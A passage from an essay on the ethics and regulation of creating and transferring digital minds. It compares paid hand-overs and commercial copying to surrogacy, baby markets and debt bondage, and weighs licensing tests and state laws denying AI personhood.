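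Concern for welfare doesn't always favour strict enforcement, either. In 2008 an English judge, Mark Hedley, had to decide whether to approve a British couple's payment to a Ukrainian surrogate of more than her expenses. The twins had already been born, and refusing would have hurt them, so he approved it. A government that found an illegally sold digital mind living happily with the couple who bought it would face the same difficulty, though it could still punish the seller.

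Welfare is also not a reason to forbid payment itself. Many governments pay foster parents, and approved adoption agencies charge fees. Screening the adults protects the children. If officials screened every couple who wanted to raise a digital mind and visited them afterwards, they could protect the mind's welfare reasonably well even if payment were involved.

The remaining purpose is to stop people from treating other people as property. Wilentz put it broadly when he wrote that there are "some things that money cannot buy". De Boer-Buquicchio connected it with the fact that international law recognises a right to found a family but no right to a child. A child has rights of its own, so it cannot be something that the state owes to an adult or that one adult owes to another. This is why the protocol condemns a sale even when the buyers are excellent parents. The reasoning does not mention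 wombs or genes, and it would apply to any digital mind that was a person. It is also the only purpose of the bans that clearly requires a rule about money. (Philosophers disagree about whether a sale wrongs a child who is well treated.)

### The hand-over, with and without a fee

If the woman gives the mind to the couple without payment, she has not sold it. The couple could also reimburse her costs, such as $6,000 for electricity and rented computers, on the same terms as they might reimburse an unpaid surrogate, provided that she produced the bills. De Boer-Buquicchio warned that vague headings such as "professional services" can hide a fee, and for a digital mind "research and development" could do the same. Even if the couple paid nothing, someone would still have to check that they were fit to raise the mind.

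Suppose instead that the couple promise her $60,000 on delivery, and that she must return it if the mind's temperament is not what they ordered. This has all the elements of a sale. The refund makes that particularly clear, because she would have done the same work whether or not the couple liked the result.

A fee for her work is a harder case. The couple might pay her $60,000 in monthly instalments while she trained the mind, on terms that let her keep the money whatever happened and did not oblige her to hand over the mind. This would satisfy the payment rules that de Boer-Buquicchio proposed for surrogates. Those rules gave the surrogate a right to keep the child partly for her own sake. Here the right could also protect the mind, because the creator could refuse to hand it over if the couple turned out to be cruel or careless. Not every creator would do this, so it would be safer to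 let an official stop the transfer as well.

Her lawyer might prefer to rely on *Johnson v. Calvert* and argue that there was no transfer. If the couple had the idea, hired her to carry it out and meant from the beginning to raise the mind, they were its parents from the first day, and her role was much like an IVF clinic's. The Calverts had a genetic tie to their child, but Sills later held the Buzzancas responsible for a girl related to neither of them, so a genetic tie might not be necessary. The argument would be much weaker if she had made the mind before advertising for a couple. She would then resemble the Californian lawyer with her inventory, even if she had only one mind to offer.

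Copying makes it harder to describe the fee as payment for work. A surrogate spends nine months on each pregnancy. The woman may have spent eight months on the first mind, but she could copy it for a second couple in an afternoon. If she charged them $60,000 too, they would hardly be paying for her time. She could fairly answer that the fee helped cover the earlier training, but people price goods this way too. The price of a novel, for example, helps cover the year it took to write.

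The protocol's definition also assumes that a child who goes to one home leaves another. If the woman kept the original and sent the couple a copy, she could say she had given up nothing. This defence should fail if the copy is a new person, because the couple would have paid for and received that person. If the copy is only another instance of the same person, it is less clear whom she has transferred.

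A ban on sales would do little about the firm in the workforce case. The firm hires out its copies but keeps them all, so it could argue that it had transferred no one.

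## Whether selling a mind wrongs it

"Selling a mind" may refer to several transactions, so the firm in the workforce case can deny that it sells anyone. Someone who pays for a digital mind might get ownership of it, custody of it while it matures, a copy of it, or some hours of its work.

An owner can use, sell or destroy a thing, but the law gives nobody that power over a human being, even a willing one. Custody is the authority to make decisions for someone who cannot yet make them, and the holder must use it for that person's good. Courts transfer custody of children through adoption, but the adults may not buy or sell it. People sell their work everywhere, and an agency may send its employees to other businesses as long as they receive wages and can quit. Football clubs pay one another millions for players, but this differs from selling people because a player can refuse the move.

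The nearest human counterpart to a copy is a clone, though the two are not close, and many countries ban reproductive cloning whether or not anyone pays. Buying a copy also leaves open what the buyer may do with the new mind. A couple who want to raise it need custody, while a company that intends to delete it after a project needs ownership. If the copy is a competent adult whom nobody controls, the buyer has paid for their creation but has no further claim on them.

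| What the buyer gets | Does the law allow it for humans? | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No | Workforce, in effect, if the copies may not leave |
| Custody | Yes, through a court, but not for a price | Hand-over |
| A copy | No counterpart, though many countries ban cloning | Workforce, and the hand-over if the creator keeps the original |
| Hours of work | Yes, if the worker can quit | Workforce |

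Selling ownership of a digital mind that is a person would wrong it even if the buyer were kind, because the buyer could resell it to someone who was not. The serious disagreements are about custody and work. Defenders of paid adoption do not usually claim a right to sell people. *A Modest Proposal to Deregulate Infant Adoptions* (1996), for example, uses the phrase "sale of parental rights" instead of "baby selling".

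### Paying for a child

The best-known argument for letting people pay for custody is that it would increase the supply of babies for adoption. Landes and Posner (1978), in *The Economics of the Baby Shortage*, blamed American adoption rules for a shortage of white infants. Agencies could pay a pregnant woman little more than her medical and living costs, so women who might have given up a baby for a larger sum kept it or had an abortion. Couples waited three to seven years to adopt. Reports put the black-market price of a baby at between $9,000 and $40,000, partly because sellers risked punishment. Landes and Posner thought that in a legal market a baby might often cost no more than a car.

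Adler and Alvarez (2020) recall in *Property Rights in Children* that many people denounced these ideas as inhumane. Landes and Posner's proposal was more cautious than its reputation suggests. They conceded that free exchange tends to satisfy the people who trade, but that nobody can presume it satisfies the child. They thought it reasonable to make every buyer pass a brief background check, mainly to exclude people who wanted to abuse or enslave a child. They also limited the proposal to newborns, because an older child might be entitled to a say.

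Their evidence that sales would not hurt children was thin, as they admitted. A study of children adopted without an agency found that at eleven they had much the same IQs and school results as other children from similar backgrounds, though they did worse on some psychological tests. Most of these children probably did not go to the highest bidder, so the study is better evidence that agencies' screening achieved little than that selling babies would be harmless.

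The supply argument is much weaker for digital minds, because anyone with the file can make more of them. Payment would give people a reason to create new minds rather than move waiting ones into homes. The minds most in need of homes might be copies whom customers no longer wanted to hire. They would sell for almost nothing, and it would probably help most to pay the families who took them in, as foster parents are paid.

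Landes and Posner also took a buyer's willingness to pay as reassurance that the child would be treated well, because few people buy a car or a television in order to smash it. Payment is less reassuring when the thing bought is as cheap as a copy. If a digital mind can talk on its first day, their reason for excluding older children also applies to it from that day. So the woman in the hand-over case could not use their argument to justify selling a mind that objected to going. The firm could not use it either, because its customers want workers and Landes and Posner were trying to find parents. The argument does not apply to the household case, which involves no payment for custody.

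### A right held in trust

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thought that paying for custody was wrong even when the buyers would make good parents. In "Is Women's Labor a Commodity?" (1990), she argued that people treat something as a commodity when they let market norms govern how they produce, exchange and enjoy it. Those norms let each side pursue its own advantage, but parents owe a child love, by which she meant an unconditional commitment to give it the care, affection and guidance it needs to grow up. They therefore hold their rights over the child in trust, and should give them up only for the child's sake. Anderson argued that a surrogate who conceives a child in order to surrender those rights for a fee treats those rights as her own property.

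Calling the sale of a mind a sale of custody does not settle whether it wrongs the mind. An uncle who manages his niece's inheritance as a trustee can resign and help to find a successor, but he may not auction the position, even if the highest bidder is honest. Similarly, a parent can have custody of a child without being entitled to sell that custody.

McLachlan and Swales reply that commercial surrogacy contracts do not commodify children or otherwise go against their interests, and that courts should enforce them. A couple who paid a fee can love their child unconditionally. Anderson could accept this and still object to how the couple obtained custody.

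In the hand-over case, much depends on whether the money influences where the mind lives. Suppose officials choose the best family and the creator receives $5,000 whichever family they choose. The mind might dislike having been created partly for a fee, but nobody has traded away its chance of a good home. Now suppose the creator accepts the highest of six bids. Even if the winning couple are excellent parents, the mind can complain that she would have sent it to worse parents if they had bid $1,000 more.

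Anderson also worried about the children surrogates keep, some of whom had said they were afraid their mothers would sell them too. A digital mind would have more reason for this fear if its creator kept it and sold copies of it, because it would know that buyers wanted a mind exactly like it.

Her argument gives no reason to object to the household case as long as the retired teacher keeps custody of the mind or gives it up for the mind's own good, but it would rule out selling custody to pay her debts. It applies less to the firm. If the 10,000 copies are competent adults, nobody holds parental rights over them, so nobody can misuse such rights by selling them.

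### What a price does to a person

In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the American legal scholar Margaret Radin gives a broader reason against selling babies. She calls a thing market-inalienable if people may give it away but may not sell it, and she puts babies in this category. The distinction needs explaining, because a parent who gives a baby up for adoption transfers the same authority as one who sells it.

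Radin's explanation depends on a distinction between personal things and fungible things, which can be replaced with money or another of the same kind without loss. If people sold babies, they would also put prices on sex, eye colour, height and predicted intelligence. Every child has these features, so parents who had never considered selling a child might start to notice what theirs would sell for, and children might wonder about it too. Radin calls this the domino theory, because commodifying some babies would lead people to think of all babies in the same way. She did not assume that this kind of thinking always spreads. Many people love their homes for reasons unrelated to money, although they know roughly what the house would sell for. With babies she considered the risk too great, and she also thought that regarding any child in market terms wrongs that child, whether or not the habit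 spreads.

Even Landes and Posner conceded that published baby prices would reveal a racial ranking, which might make racial tension worse.

Prices could do more damage among digital minds, because copies start out alike. A customer who deleted one could buy another and have everything he had originally paid for, which is what Radin means by fungible. A price list would also show which characters buyers preferred. If obedient minds cost $900 and argumentative ones $300, an argumentative mind could see how much its opinions had lowered its market value. The teacher's digital daughter could make the same comparison, even though nobody had ever offered her for sale. So although Radin's argument doesn't count against the household, it gives the family a reason to object to the firm.

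In the hand-over case, Radin's view would allow the gift and forbid the sale. She did not regard all sales as equally bad, and distinguished selling a baby to people who want to take care of it from selling a baby or an adult to people who only want to use their abilities. A firm that sold its copies outright would be making the second kind of sale. In a footnote, she considered whether allowing sales of babies produced for the market might be riskier than allowing sales of unwanted babies. She doubted that the law could distinguish the two, because a seller can call any child unwanted. A firm that made 500 spare copies could likewise call them unwanted.

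Radin was reluctant to forbid sales by people who had nothing else to sell. A ban might protect a poor woman's dignity but leave her poorer, which Radin called a double bind. As a compromise, she favored decriminalizing prostitution but prohibiting pimping and probably advertising. People who make digital minds are unlikely to be so desperate, but the minds might be. A free copy that could not afford its hardware might sell a copy of itself. Banning the sale would protect the new copy but might leave the old one unable to keep running. Radin thought such dilemmas gave society a reason to change the circumstances that caused them, which here would mean making sure that minds had hardware to run on.

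### Whether a price has to be an insult

Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, call an objection to a market semiotic when it rests on the attitude that buying and selling express. They reply that the meaning of money depends on custom. Cash in a red envelope is a warm present at Chinese New Year, but elsewhere a gift of cash may seem to show little effort. They think that if a market benefits people and the only objection is what it symbolises, people should change the symbolism. Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, describes their view as applying whenever a market would improve the supply or quality of something, or people's access to it.

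This is a good reply to someone who objects to any payment for a digital mind because payment looks bad. If the couple in the hand-over case pay a modest fee, love the mind and never mention the money again, it is hard to see what is insulting about the payment. The reply is weaker against objections about power or harm. An owner who gives a slave away as a wedding present wrongs the slave no less than one who sells him. The reply also doesn't remove Radin's worry that children would start to measure their own value, although Brennan and Jaworski could say that people might learn not to.

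The test of supply, access and quality also suits goods that have no interests. If a market makes minds cheaper and more obedient, buyers can more easily get a product they prefer, but the minds may be no better off.

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that the symbolism of markets varies, and that it matters less than the benefits they bring. He argues that some sales are still objectionable because they involve a wrong attitude towards the thing sold, whatever the sale symbolises. For example, a couple in a country where putting a price on a mind is a compliment might buy one on terms that let them return it for a full refund if it is not affectionate enough within thirty days. Despite the custom, the mind's place in the family would still depend on its performance.

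Jonker also discusses the philosopher Booth's proposal that anyone who accepts a market price for a good accepts that it can be compared with a sum of money. This would be true in every culture, but it is weaker evidence of disrespect than it sounds. A court that awards a widow damages for her husband's death also compares a life with a sum of money, and few widows think the court has insulted him. The refund clause seems a better sign of disrespect than the price.

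### When a market in work is harmful

The firm sells the copies' work. It does not sell custody of them or, if we take its word for it, ownership. People sell their work every day, so whether the firm's business wrongs the copies depends on the conditions under which they work.

Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, gives four criteria for calling a market noxious. Two concern how people come to trade. They may know too little about what they are agreeing to, or someone else may agree for them. Or one side may be so poor or dependent that it would accept almost any terms. The other two concern results. A market may leave individuals without a minimum of well-being or control over their lives, or it may damage society, for example by making people servile or undermining democracy. A high score on even one criterion can make a market noxious. Satz gives the example of diamonds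 that pay for civil wars. Diamonds are not in themselves unfit for sale, but this trade prolongs wars that kill thousands, and most of the victims had no part in the trade.

In her book, Satz treats a market's effect on equality as more important than its symbolism. *Satz and Semiotics* argues that Brennan and Jaworski were wrong to read her as raising a semiotic objection, and her four criteria for noxious markets support that argument.

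The way a paid hand-over comes about counts against it, because the mind depends entirely on adults who bargain on its behalf, much as working children depend on parents who arrange their jobs. The results may be good if the couple are good, so Satz's approach would require evidence about what usually happens to minds sold in this way. The teacher's mind is just as dependent, but she is not trading it, so there is no market to assess.

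The firm could do badly on all four of Satz's criteria. Its copies did not negotiate their terms, and they depend on its machines to run. They might work without rest, and customers might get used to giving orders to persons who cannot refuse. For Satz, two people have equal status only if each can make claims on the other without needing the other's permission. A copy that the firm can pause for complaining does not have that status.

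*A Mistake in the Commodification Debate* (2017) describes Anderson and Satz as judging a market by its individual transactions. This seems only partly true of Satz. She points out that it may make sense for one poor family to send a child to work, but if many families do, adult wages fall until poor parents have little choice but to do the same. Copying digital minds could have a similar effect. One bookkeeper who accepts low pay makes little difference to others. But if a firm has 10,000 copies of that bookkeeper, a customer never has to offer any of them more, because another will do the same job. Each copy's contract could look fair by itself even though the copy has no bargaining power.

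### Making workers for profit

Chomanski (2021), in *If robots are people, can they be made for profit?*, thinks some of these problems could be solved and defends the commercial creation of artificial persons under suitable institutions. He considers it manipulative to design a mind with an overwhelming wish to serve, but thinks a company could make workers for profit if they liked their work only moderately, had interests outside it and were free to resign.

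Each condition answers a different objection. If a worker likes her job only moderately, her maker has left her some reason to consider other lives. Outside interests give her something to leave for. If she is free to resign, the company does not own her, and she has some way to refuse bad terms.

A copy would need more than permission to be free to resign. If it stops running when it leaves, resigning amounts to suicide, and hardly any copy would do it. The firm would have to let it take its file and memories elsewhere, and somebody would have to supply hardware until it found other work. The copy would also need to know that other employers existed, because a worker who knows only the firm's customers cannot compare their offers with anything.

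The workforce case fails these conditions because the firm keeps control of the copies. If it gave up control, it would resemble an employment agency that had created its own staff. A customer might pay $30 for an hour of a copy's work, with $20 going to the copy and $10 to the firm. Earning money from bringing someone into the world is not sinister, since midwives and fertility clinics do it too, but unlike the firm's share, their fees do not depend on what the child does afterwards.

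A rival could hire the copies away from the firm. The rival did not pay to develop them, so it could offer $25 an hour and still make a profit. If enough copies accepted, the firm would never recover what it had spent. An obvious solution would be to let the copies resign only after they had repaid the cost of making them.

### A debt for having been created

In an invented example, a mind costs $60 million to develop and the firm makes 10,000 copies, so each copy's share is $6,000. The firm withholds $10 from a copy's wages for each hour it works. The copy repays its share in 600 hours, which is fifteen weeks at forty hours a week, or twenty-five days without stopping. After that it keeps all its wages and may go where it likes.

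Many human workers would envy these terms, since the copy is free within months, while a graduate may spend twenty years repaying a student loan. The sum also looks fair, because all 10,000 copies pay the same amount and the firm recovers only what it spent.

*Sex Robot Matters* (Technology and Society, 2017) describes debt bondage as a person's pledge of labour for a debt or obligation. The United Nations' 1956 convention on practices similar to slavery defines it more narrowly. A pledge of labour is debt bondage only if the work, fairly valued, does not count towards the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are not limited and defined. The firm could argue that its arrangement falls outside this definition, because every hour of work reduces the balance and the work ends after 600 hours.

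Small changes to these terms could make the debt grow. Suppose the firm also charges $2 an hour for hardware, day and night, and finds a copy only four hours of work a day. The copy pays off $40 and incurs $48 in new charges, so its debt grows by $8 a day. After a year it owes $8,920. The firm sets the hardware charge and assigns the work, so it can keep the copy in debt for as long as it likes. Satz compares the position of someone who pledges her labour for a loan she can never hope to repay with that of a serf.

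Even on the original terms, the copies may not be free to leave before they have paid. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the US Supreme Court distinguished people who are forced to work off a debt from people who agree to do so and can stop at any time, at the risk of being sued for damages. If the firm locks a copy's file until hour 600, the copy belongs to the first group, however short the term.

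More basically, the copy may not owe the firm anything. Most debts arise because someone agreed to them, and the copy did not exist when the firm spent the money. The firm could present a contract as soon as the copy started up, but the copy would probably sign anything if the firm had designed it to be agreeable and it had no other computer to run on.

People sometimes owe money for help they never requested. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient can usually charge for it, because the patient was in danger and would almost certainly have agreed. But nobody is in danger before they exist, so creating a mind does not rescue it from anything. The firm is more like a decorator who paints your house while you are on holiday and sends you a bill, which you don't owe even if you like the colour.

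The firm could reply that its copies enjoy their lives and that life is a larger benefit than a coat of paint. That might give the copies a reason to be grateful, but it does not mean they owe the firm $6,000. Parents give their children the same benefit and cannot bill them for it, and Kant reached the same conclusion about the cost of raising a child. If Cholbi is right that procreators wrong the people they create and owe them compensation, the firm ought to be paying the copies.

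The $6,000 figure also depends on how many copies the firm made, which no copy chose. If the firm had made 1,000 copies, each would have owed $60,000 and worked 6,000 hours, which is almost three years at forty hours a week. If it had made 100,000, each would have owed $600. Nor did any copy cause its share of the cost, since the firm had spent nearly all the money before it made the first one, and making one fewer would have saved only a little electricity.

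The closest human comparison is bonded labour, in which children have sometimes inherited their parents' debts and worked to repay them. Few people believe that such a child owes the lender anything, even if the sum is small. The copy's position is arguably worse, because its creditor also decided to create it and could have chosen how it would feel about the debt.

A deduction of $10 an hour is not wrong in itself. An employment agency might take the same amount from what a customer pays, and the workers might think it a reasonable price for finding them jobs. It matters whether a copy that resigns after 100 hours still owes the firm money. If the firm says the copy owes another $5,000, the firm is collecting a debt for having created it. If the copy owes nothing, the firm has taken a commission on work already done and must bear the rest of the loss itself, as investors do when a product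 fails. A copy that had been free for some time could still borrow $6,000 for better hardware, and it would owe that money because it could have turned the loan down.

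## How a licensing rule could tell the cases apart

American law treats AI systems as property, and some states have begun to rule out treating them as anything else. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or take related steps. Four states have enacted such a bill, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the bills. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or owe legal duties, and it need not be human. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that corporations, ships and municipalities already qualify.

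Idaho acted first, in 2022. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", nor shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". Existing corporations keep their status. The Utah Legislature followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids governmental entities to grant legal personhood to AI, plants, land or the weather, or to recognise it in them. The bill as introduced, *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), counted courts and the legislature itself as governmental entities and defined personhood as legal rights and obligations.

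The other two laws are closer to definitions, although AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes all four as bans. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislators took the ban out of their 2023 bill and kept only a general definition of "person". LegiList's *SB 837* shows that Tennessee's senate cut a longer bill down to one clause. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, "person" in Tennessee's code has since April 2026 excluded AI, software, computer hardware and any type of machine.

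Other states may go further. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). An Ohio bill, still in a House committee in April 2026, would declare AI systems nonsentient. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property, running a company or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

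A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that these laws close the question permanently. But until Utah's legislature repeals its law, no judge there may find that a particular digital mind is a person, however good the evidence.

### Why a ban on personhood cannot sort creators

These laws classify what someone has made, regardless of why she made it. In Idaho, the retired teacher who raises a digital daughter at home and the firm that hires out 10,000 copies would both be owners of files. A Missouri bill could make it harder for the teacher to act like a parent, since she might break the law by letting her grown daughter move out. According to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives, owners would have to keep control of any AI system that could affect people's welfare, and failing to supervise it could count as negligence.

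A state can still protect things that are not persons. A dog has no legal personhood, but torturing one is a crime. Idaho could therefore make creators provide hardware and submit to inspections without changing its statute. It would have more trouble giving a mind the right to resign, keep its wages or sue, because those are the rights of a person.

To tell parents from manufacturers, officials would also need facts about the creator. They could base licensing tests on what she intends, who is paying, whether the mind can leave, and how many minds she is making.

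### A declared intention to rear

The first test would be whether the applicant, or somebody she names, means to raise the mind. The teacher could show the official her savings, her computers, a plan for the first few years and a letter from a friend who would take over if she died. Adoption agencies already collect this kind of evidence. The official would learn more by coming back after a year to see whether she had done what she promised.

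In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that something like child protection services may be necessary, because people could imprison or mistreat digital minds unseen inside private computers. They add that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, which would see everything, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. This might intrude less on the teacher than a social worker would, but the inspector would have to give up part of its life after every visit, which it might reasonably mind.

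The test would wrongly turn away someone who wanted to make a competent adult mind, give it money and set it free, because that mind would not need rearing. It would also favour confident liars over applicants who admitted to doubts.

A firm could evade the rule by naming its own staff as the copies' parents. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay on why governments should eventually make rules for digital minds, warns of "ethical treatment washing", in which companies adjust an interface so that the minds seem happy to users without making them any happier. A firm could similarly fake family life. Officials could make this harder by licensing one mind at a time and issuing the next licence only once the previous mind was doing well. The delay would hold up a firm that wanted 10,000 workers but hardly affect most families.

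### A ban on transfer for payment

Officials could find better evidence about money than about a creator's intentions. They could read the contract, trace the bank transfers and ask what she would have earned if she had kept the mind.

She might call the price an adoption fee. Genuine agencies also charge fees, so the official would have to find out what hers covers. An agency's fee covers expenses such as social workers' time, which costs much the same whether the child is clever or dull. If she asks $40,000 for a mind that speaks forty languages and $4,000 for a shy one, her fee is a price for the mind. Limiting her to documented costs would help, although she could inflate them by hiring her own company to provide "counselling". She could also sell the couple a $5,000 computer for $45,000 and include the mind for free, or sell them a company whose only asset is the mind.

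A strict ban would also stop some good transactions. Before the American Civil War, free Black people sometimes bought enslaved relatives to release them. A charity might want to do the same for minds belonging to a bankrupt firm, and a ban on all payments would leave those minds with the firm's creditors. Legislators could exempt purchases that release a mind from all ownership, but this could encourage people to make minds in order to be paid for releasing them.

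The main weakness of the test is that the firm in the workforce case passes it by never transferring its copies. A ban on payment also would not stop a creator from giving a mind to someone cruel, or stop someone from stealing one. Bostrom and Shulman think that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and trafficking.

### A ban on creation for compulsory work

This test targets the firm. Officials could look for a lock on the copies' files, check whether wages reach accounts that the copies control, and count how many copies have left. The firm's business plan would help show why it made the copies. If the firm tells investors to expect five years of income from each copy, it probably does not expect many to resign.

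An inspector could also pick 100 copies at random and offer each a month of free hardware elsewhere and a talk with an independent adviser. If the firm refuses to let them go, the inspector can treat the case as manufacture. If all 100 stay, they may have good jobs, or the firm may have designed them never to want anything else.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they don't think consent always protects it. A company could engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant mind could copy itself repeatedly because customers liked compliance, until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". A ban on compulsory work would forbid locks and threats, but it would still allow a company to design an AI that wants the work, like Petersen's willing launderer.

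A firm might call the first five years of a copy's labour contract an apprenticeship, pay very little, and forbid the copy to leave until it had repaid its training. This would look familiar, because human apprentices have worked under similar terms. But a human apprentice learns a new skill, while a copy of a bookkeeper can already keep books on its first day. To check whether the apprenticeship is real, an official could ask what the copy will learn, who decides when it has learned enough, and whether it can take the skill to another employer.

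Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the economics of software might require some restriction on AIs selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, because otherwise nobody would invest in training them. Such a restriction would stop a rival from hiring the copies away cheaply. But if everything a copy knows how to do belongs to the firm, then even when the firm is honest, the copy may be free to leave but unable to earn a living anywhere else.

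A clumsily written ban on compelled work could cause problems for families. Children can't resign, and most parents make them do some chores. A mother who made her digital daughter practise arithmetic and help with the household accounts would be compelling work of a kind. Officials would need to distinguish tasks that help a young mind grow up from tasks that someone else profits from. They already try to do this for human children on family farms, though they don't always succeed.

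### A cap on number

Bostrom and Shulman give several reasons for regulating how AIs reproduce. If anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either control their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. A universal basic income would soon become unaffordable if people could create recipients by copying files. They also argue that companies and states may lack a parent's normal instincts and sympathies, so regulation must prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

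*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that copying a mind may be much cheaper than protecting it. A state that promises legal protection to every digital mind therefore has to limit their number to what its officials can handle. For example, if it had 50 inspectors who could each visit 200 minds a year, the limit would be 10,000. The firm in the workforce case would use up the whole allowance.

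The number of minds each creator makes seems the easiest thing to check. Officials could require creators to register each mind, and compare the register with the electricity their data centres use. They would also have to decide what counts as a separate mind. The teacher would be sensible to keep a backup of her daughter, for example, and a stored file that nobody runs is probably not a second daughter.

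Speed would cause a bigger problem. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind running twice as fast lives through twice as much time. Under a cap of ten copies, the firm could, with enough hardware, run each one at 1,000 times normal speed and get as much work as from 10,000 copies at normal speed. Each copy would experience 1,000 years of work in every calendar year, which could easily be worse than what the cap prevented. The firm could also split itself into 1,000 companies with ten minds each, but that would be easier to detect.

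A cap would also exclude people who had done nothing wrong. A charity that could bring up 50 digital minds well would have to stop at ten, while a household that neglected one would be within the limit.

The table applies the four tests to the three cases, with the cap at ten minds per creator.

| Test | Household | Hand-over | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody declares an intention to rear | Passes | Passes if the couple's intention counts | Fails, unless officials accept staff as parents |
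| No transfer for payment | Passes | Passes as a gift, fails as a sale | Passes, because the firm keeps the copies |
| No creation for compulsory work | Passes | Passes | Fails if the copies may not leave |
| No more than ten minds | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the firm splits up |

A ban on compulsory work is the best test for the firm's case, and only a ban on paid transfers distinguishes a gift from a sale in the hand-over case. A government could use both. The teacher passes every test, but so would a teacher who had designed her one digital daughter to adore her and never disagree. None of the tests covers how the creator designed the mind, which most concerned Habermas and the other opponents of making persons to order.

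### Whether to make it a crime

Officials could refuse a licence to someone who designs servile minds, or the state could go further and imprison her. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, opposes prison in most cases, even if making such minds is wrong and harms them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Making an act a crime means threatening people with force and, in the end, locking them up.
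2. Some ways of shaping another person's life are wrong, but not wrong enough to justify that response.
3. Designing a servile artificial person is similar to these.
4. Therefore the state should not make it a crime, except perhaps where the servility is extreme.

Chomanski supports the second step with stories. The McDonalds have a son, Ronald, only so that he will work on their farm, and they bring him up to obey, though they would grudgingly let him leave. Their neighbour Denny is so appalled that she locks the parents in her barn for a year. Denny has plainly gone too far, and Chomanski thinks the state would too if it did the same. He thinks this is also true if the McDonalds give Ronald genes that make him likely to be obedient and to enjoy farm work.

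One could object that programming a mind is more like drugging someone. Chomanski considers a professor who slips a mind-control pill into a student's water so that she will take up philosophy. He accepts that force might be justified in that case, because the pill overrides a character the student already had. Programming a new mind doesn't do this, because the mind has no character before it is made.

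Chomanski's exception covers cases such as Schwitzgebel and Garza's robot servant, who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. Chomanski doubts that legislators could draw a precise line between this and milder servility. He suggests a deliberately vague law against engineering beings with "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which communities could each apply in their own way.

The best reply is that the argument from the barn story would also rule out ordinary law enforcement. Denny would have gone too far if she had locked up a restaurant owner for keeping a filthy kitchen, or a man for cheating on his taxes. Yet most people accept that the state may close the kitchen and prosecute the cheat, because it has published rules, courts and a right of appeal, which Denny lacks. Chomanski partly anticipates this reply. He thinks the treatment would look excessive even if a police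 chief carried it out, and that a ban on advising students would be no better if the professor were caged for ignoring it. But the state also uses force to uphold driving licence rules, and few people conclude that it should let everyone drive.

The farm is also a poor guide to the workforce case because Ronald is one boy, while a firm could make 10,000 copies of one obedient mind in an afternoon. If Bostrom and Shulman are right about the market effects of compliant minds, other workers would be harmed too, including minds not designed to be servile. Even a strict liberal thinks the state may prevent harm to others. Chomanski's argument is therefore a weak reason to give the firm a licence, though it is a good reason not to jail a hobbyist who makes one over-eager helper.

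### One licence for every creator

A government could also issue one kind of licence to all creators instead of trying to sort them into parents and manufacturers. The teacher, the woman in the hand-over case and the firm would all have to put money aside for the mind's hardware, allow inspections, give up any claim to own the mind, and let it leave once it could manage alone. Only a young mind would need a guardian, whoever had made it.

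A single licence would remove the incentive to pose as a parent. It would also suit mixed cases, such as a company that sells virtual friends both to people who want a child and to people who want a toy. And it would treat similar minds alike. Suppose the firm copies the teacher's grown daughter. Under separate rules for families and factories, the daughter and the copy would have different protections, although both remember the same childhood. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They add that equal status need not mean equal treatment in every respect, so their principle supports a single licence but doesn't require one.

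One objection is that compliance would cost small creators far more per mind. If it required a lawyer and an auditor at a total of $50,000 a year, the firm would pay $5 per copy, while the teacher would pay the whole $50,000 for one daughter. A licence meant to be neutral could therefore leave the creation of minds entirely to companies. Charging per mind and keeping the paperwork short for small creators would solve most of this problem.

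Privacy is harder to settle. People who value family life will want a higher threshold for reading the memories of the teacher's daughter than for entering a data centre, because inspectors would learn what she and the teacher say to each other at home rather than how a business works. Defenders of the single licence could reply that the privacy belongs partly to the daughter, and that a copy in a data centre has private thoughts too.

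Opponents of making persons as products would object that the single licence still lets the firm go ahead if it behaves well afterwards. They would prefer a stricter option. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* suggests that governments might do better to begin with minimal rules focused on preventing the creation of digital minds, because giving them a full place in markets and courts would be extremely difficult in the near term and could provoke a backlash. Under such rules nobody would get a licence, and the teacher would have no special ground for an exception.

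Under a single licence, a government must also choose one burden of proof for everybody, whereas a family category lets it give the teacher the benefit of the doubt and deny it to the firm. Legislators might get much the same result by requiring stronger evidence for larger numbers of minds, since a mistake would hurt one mind in the teacher's case and 10,000 in the firm's.
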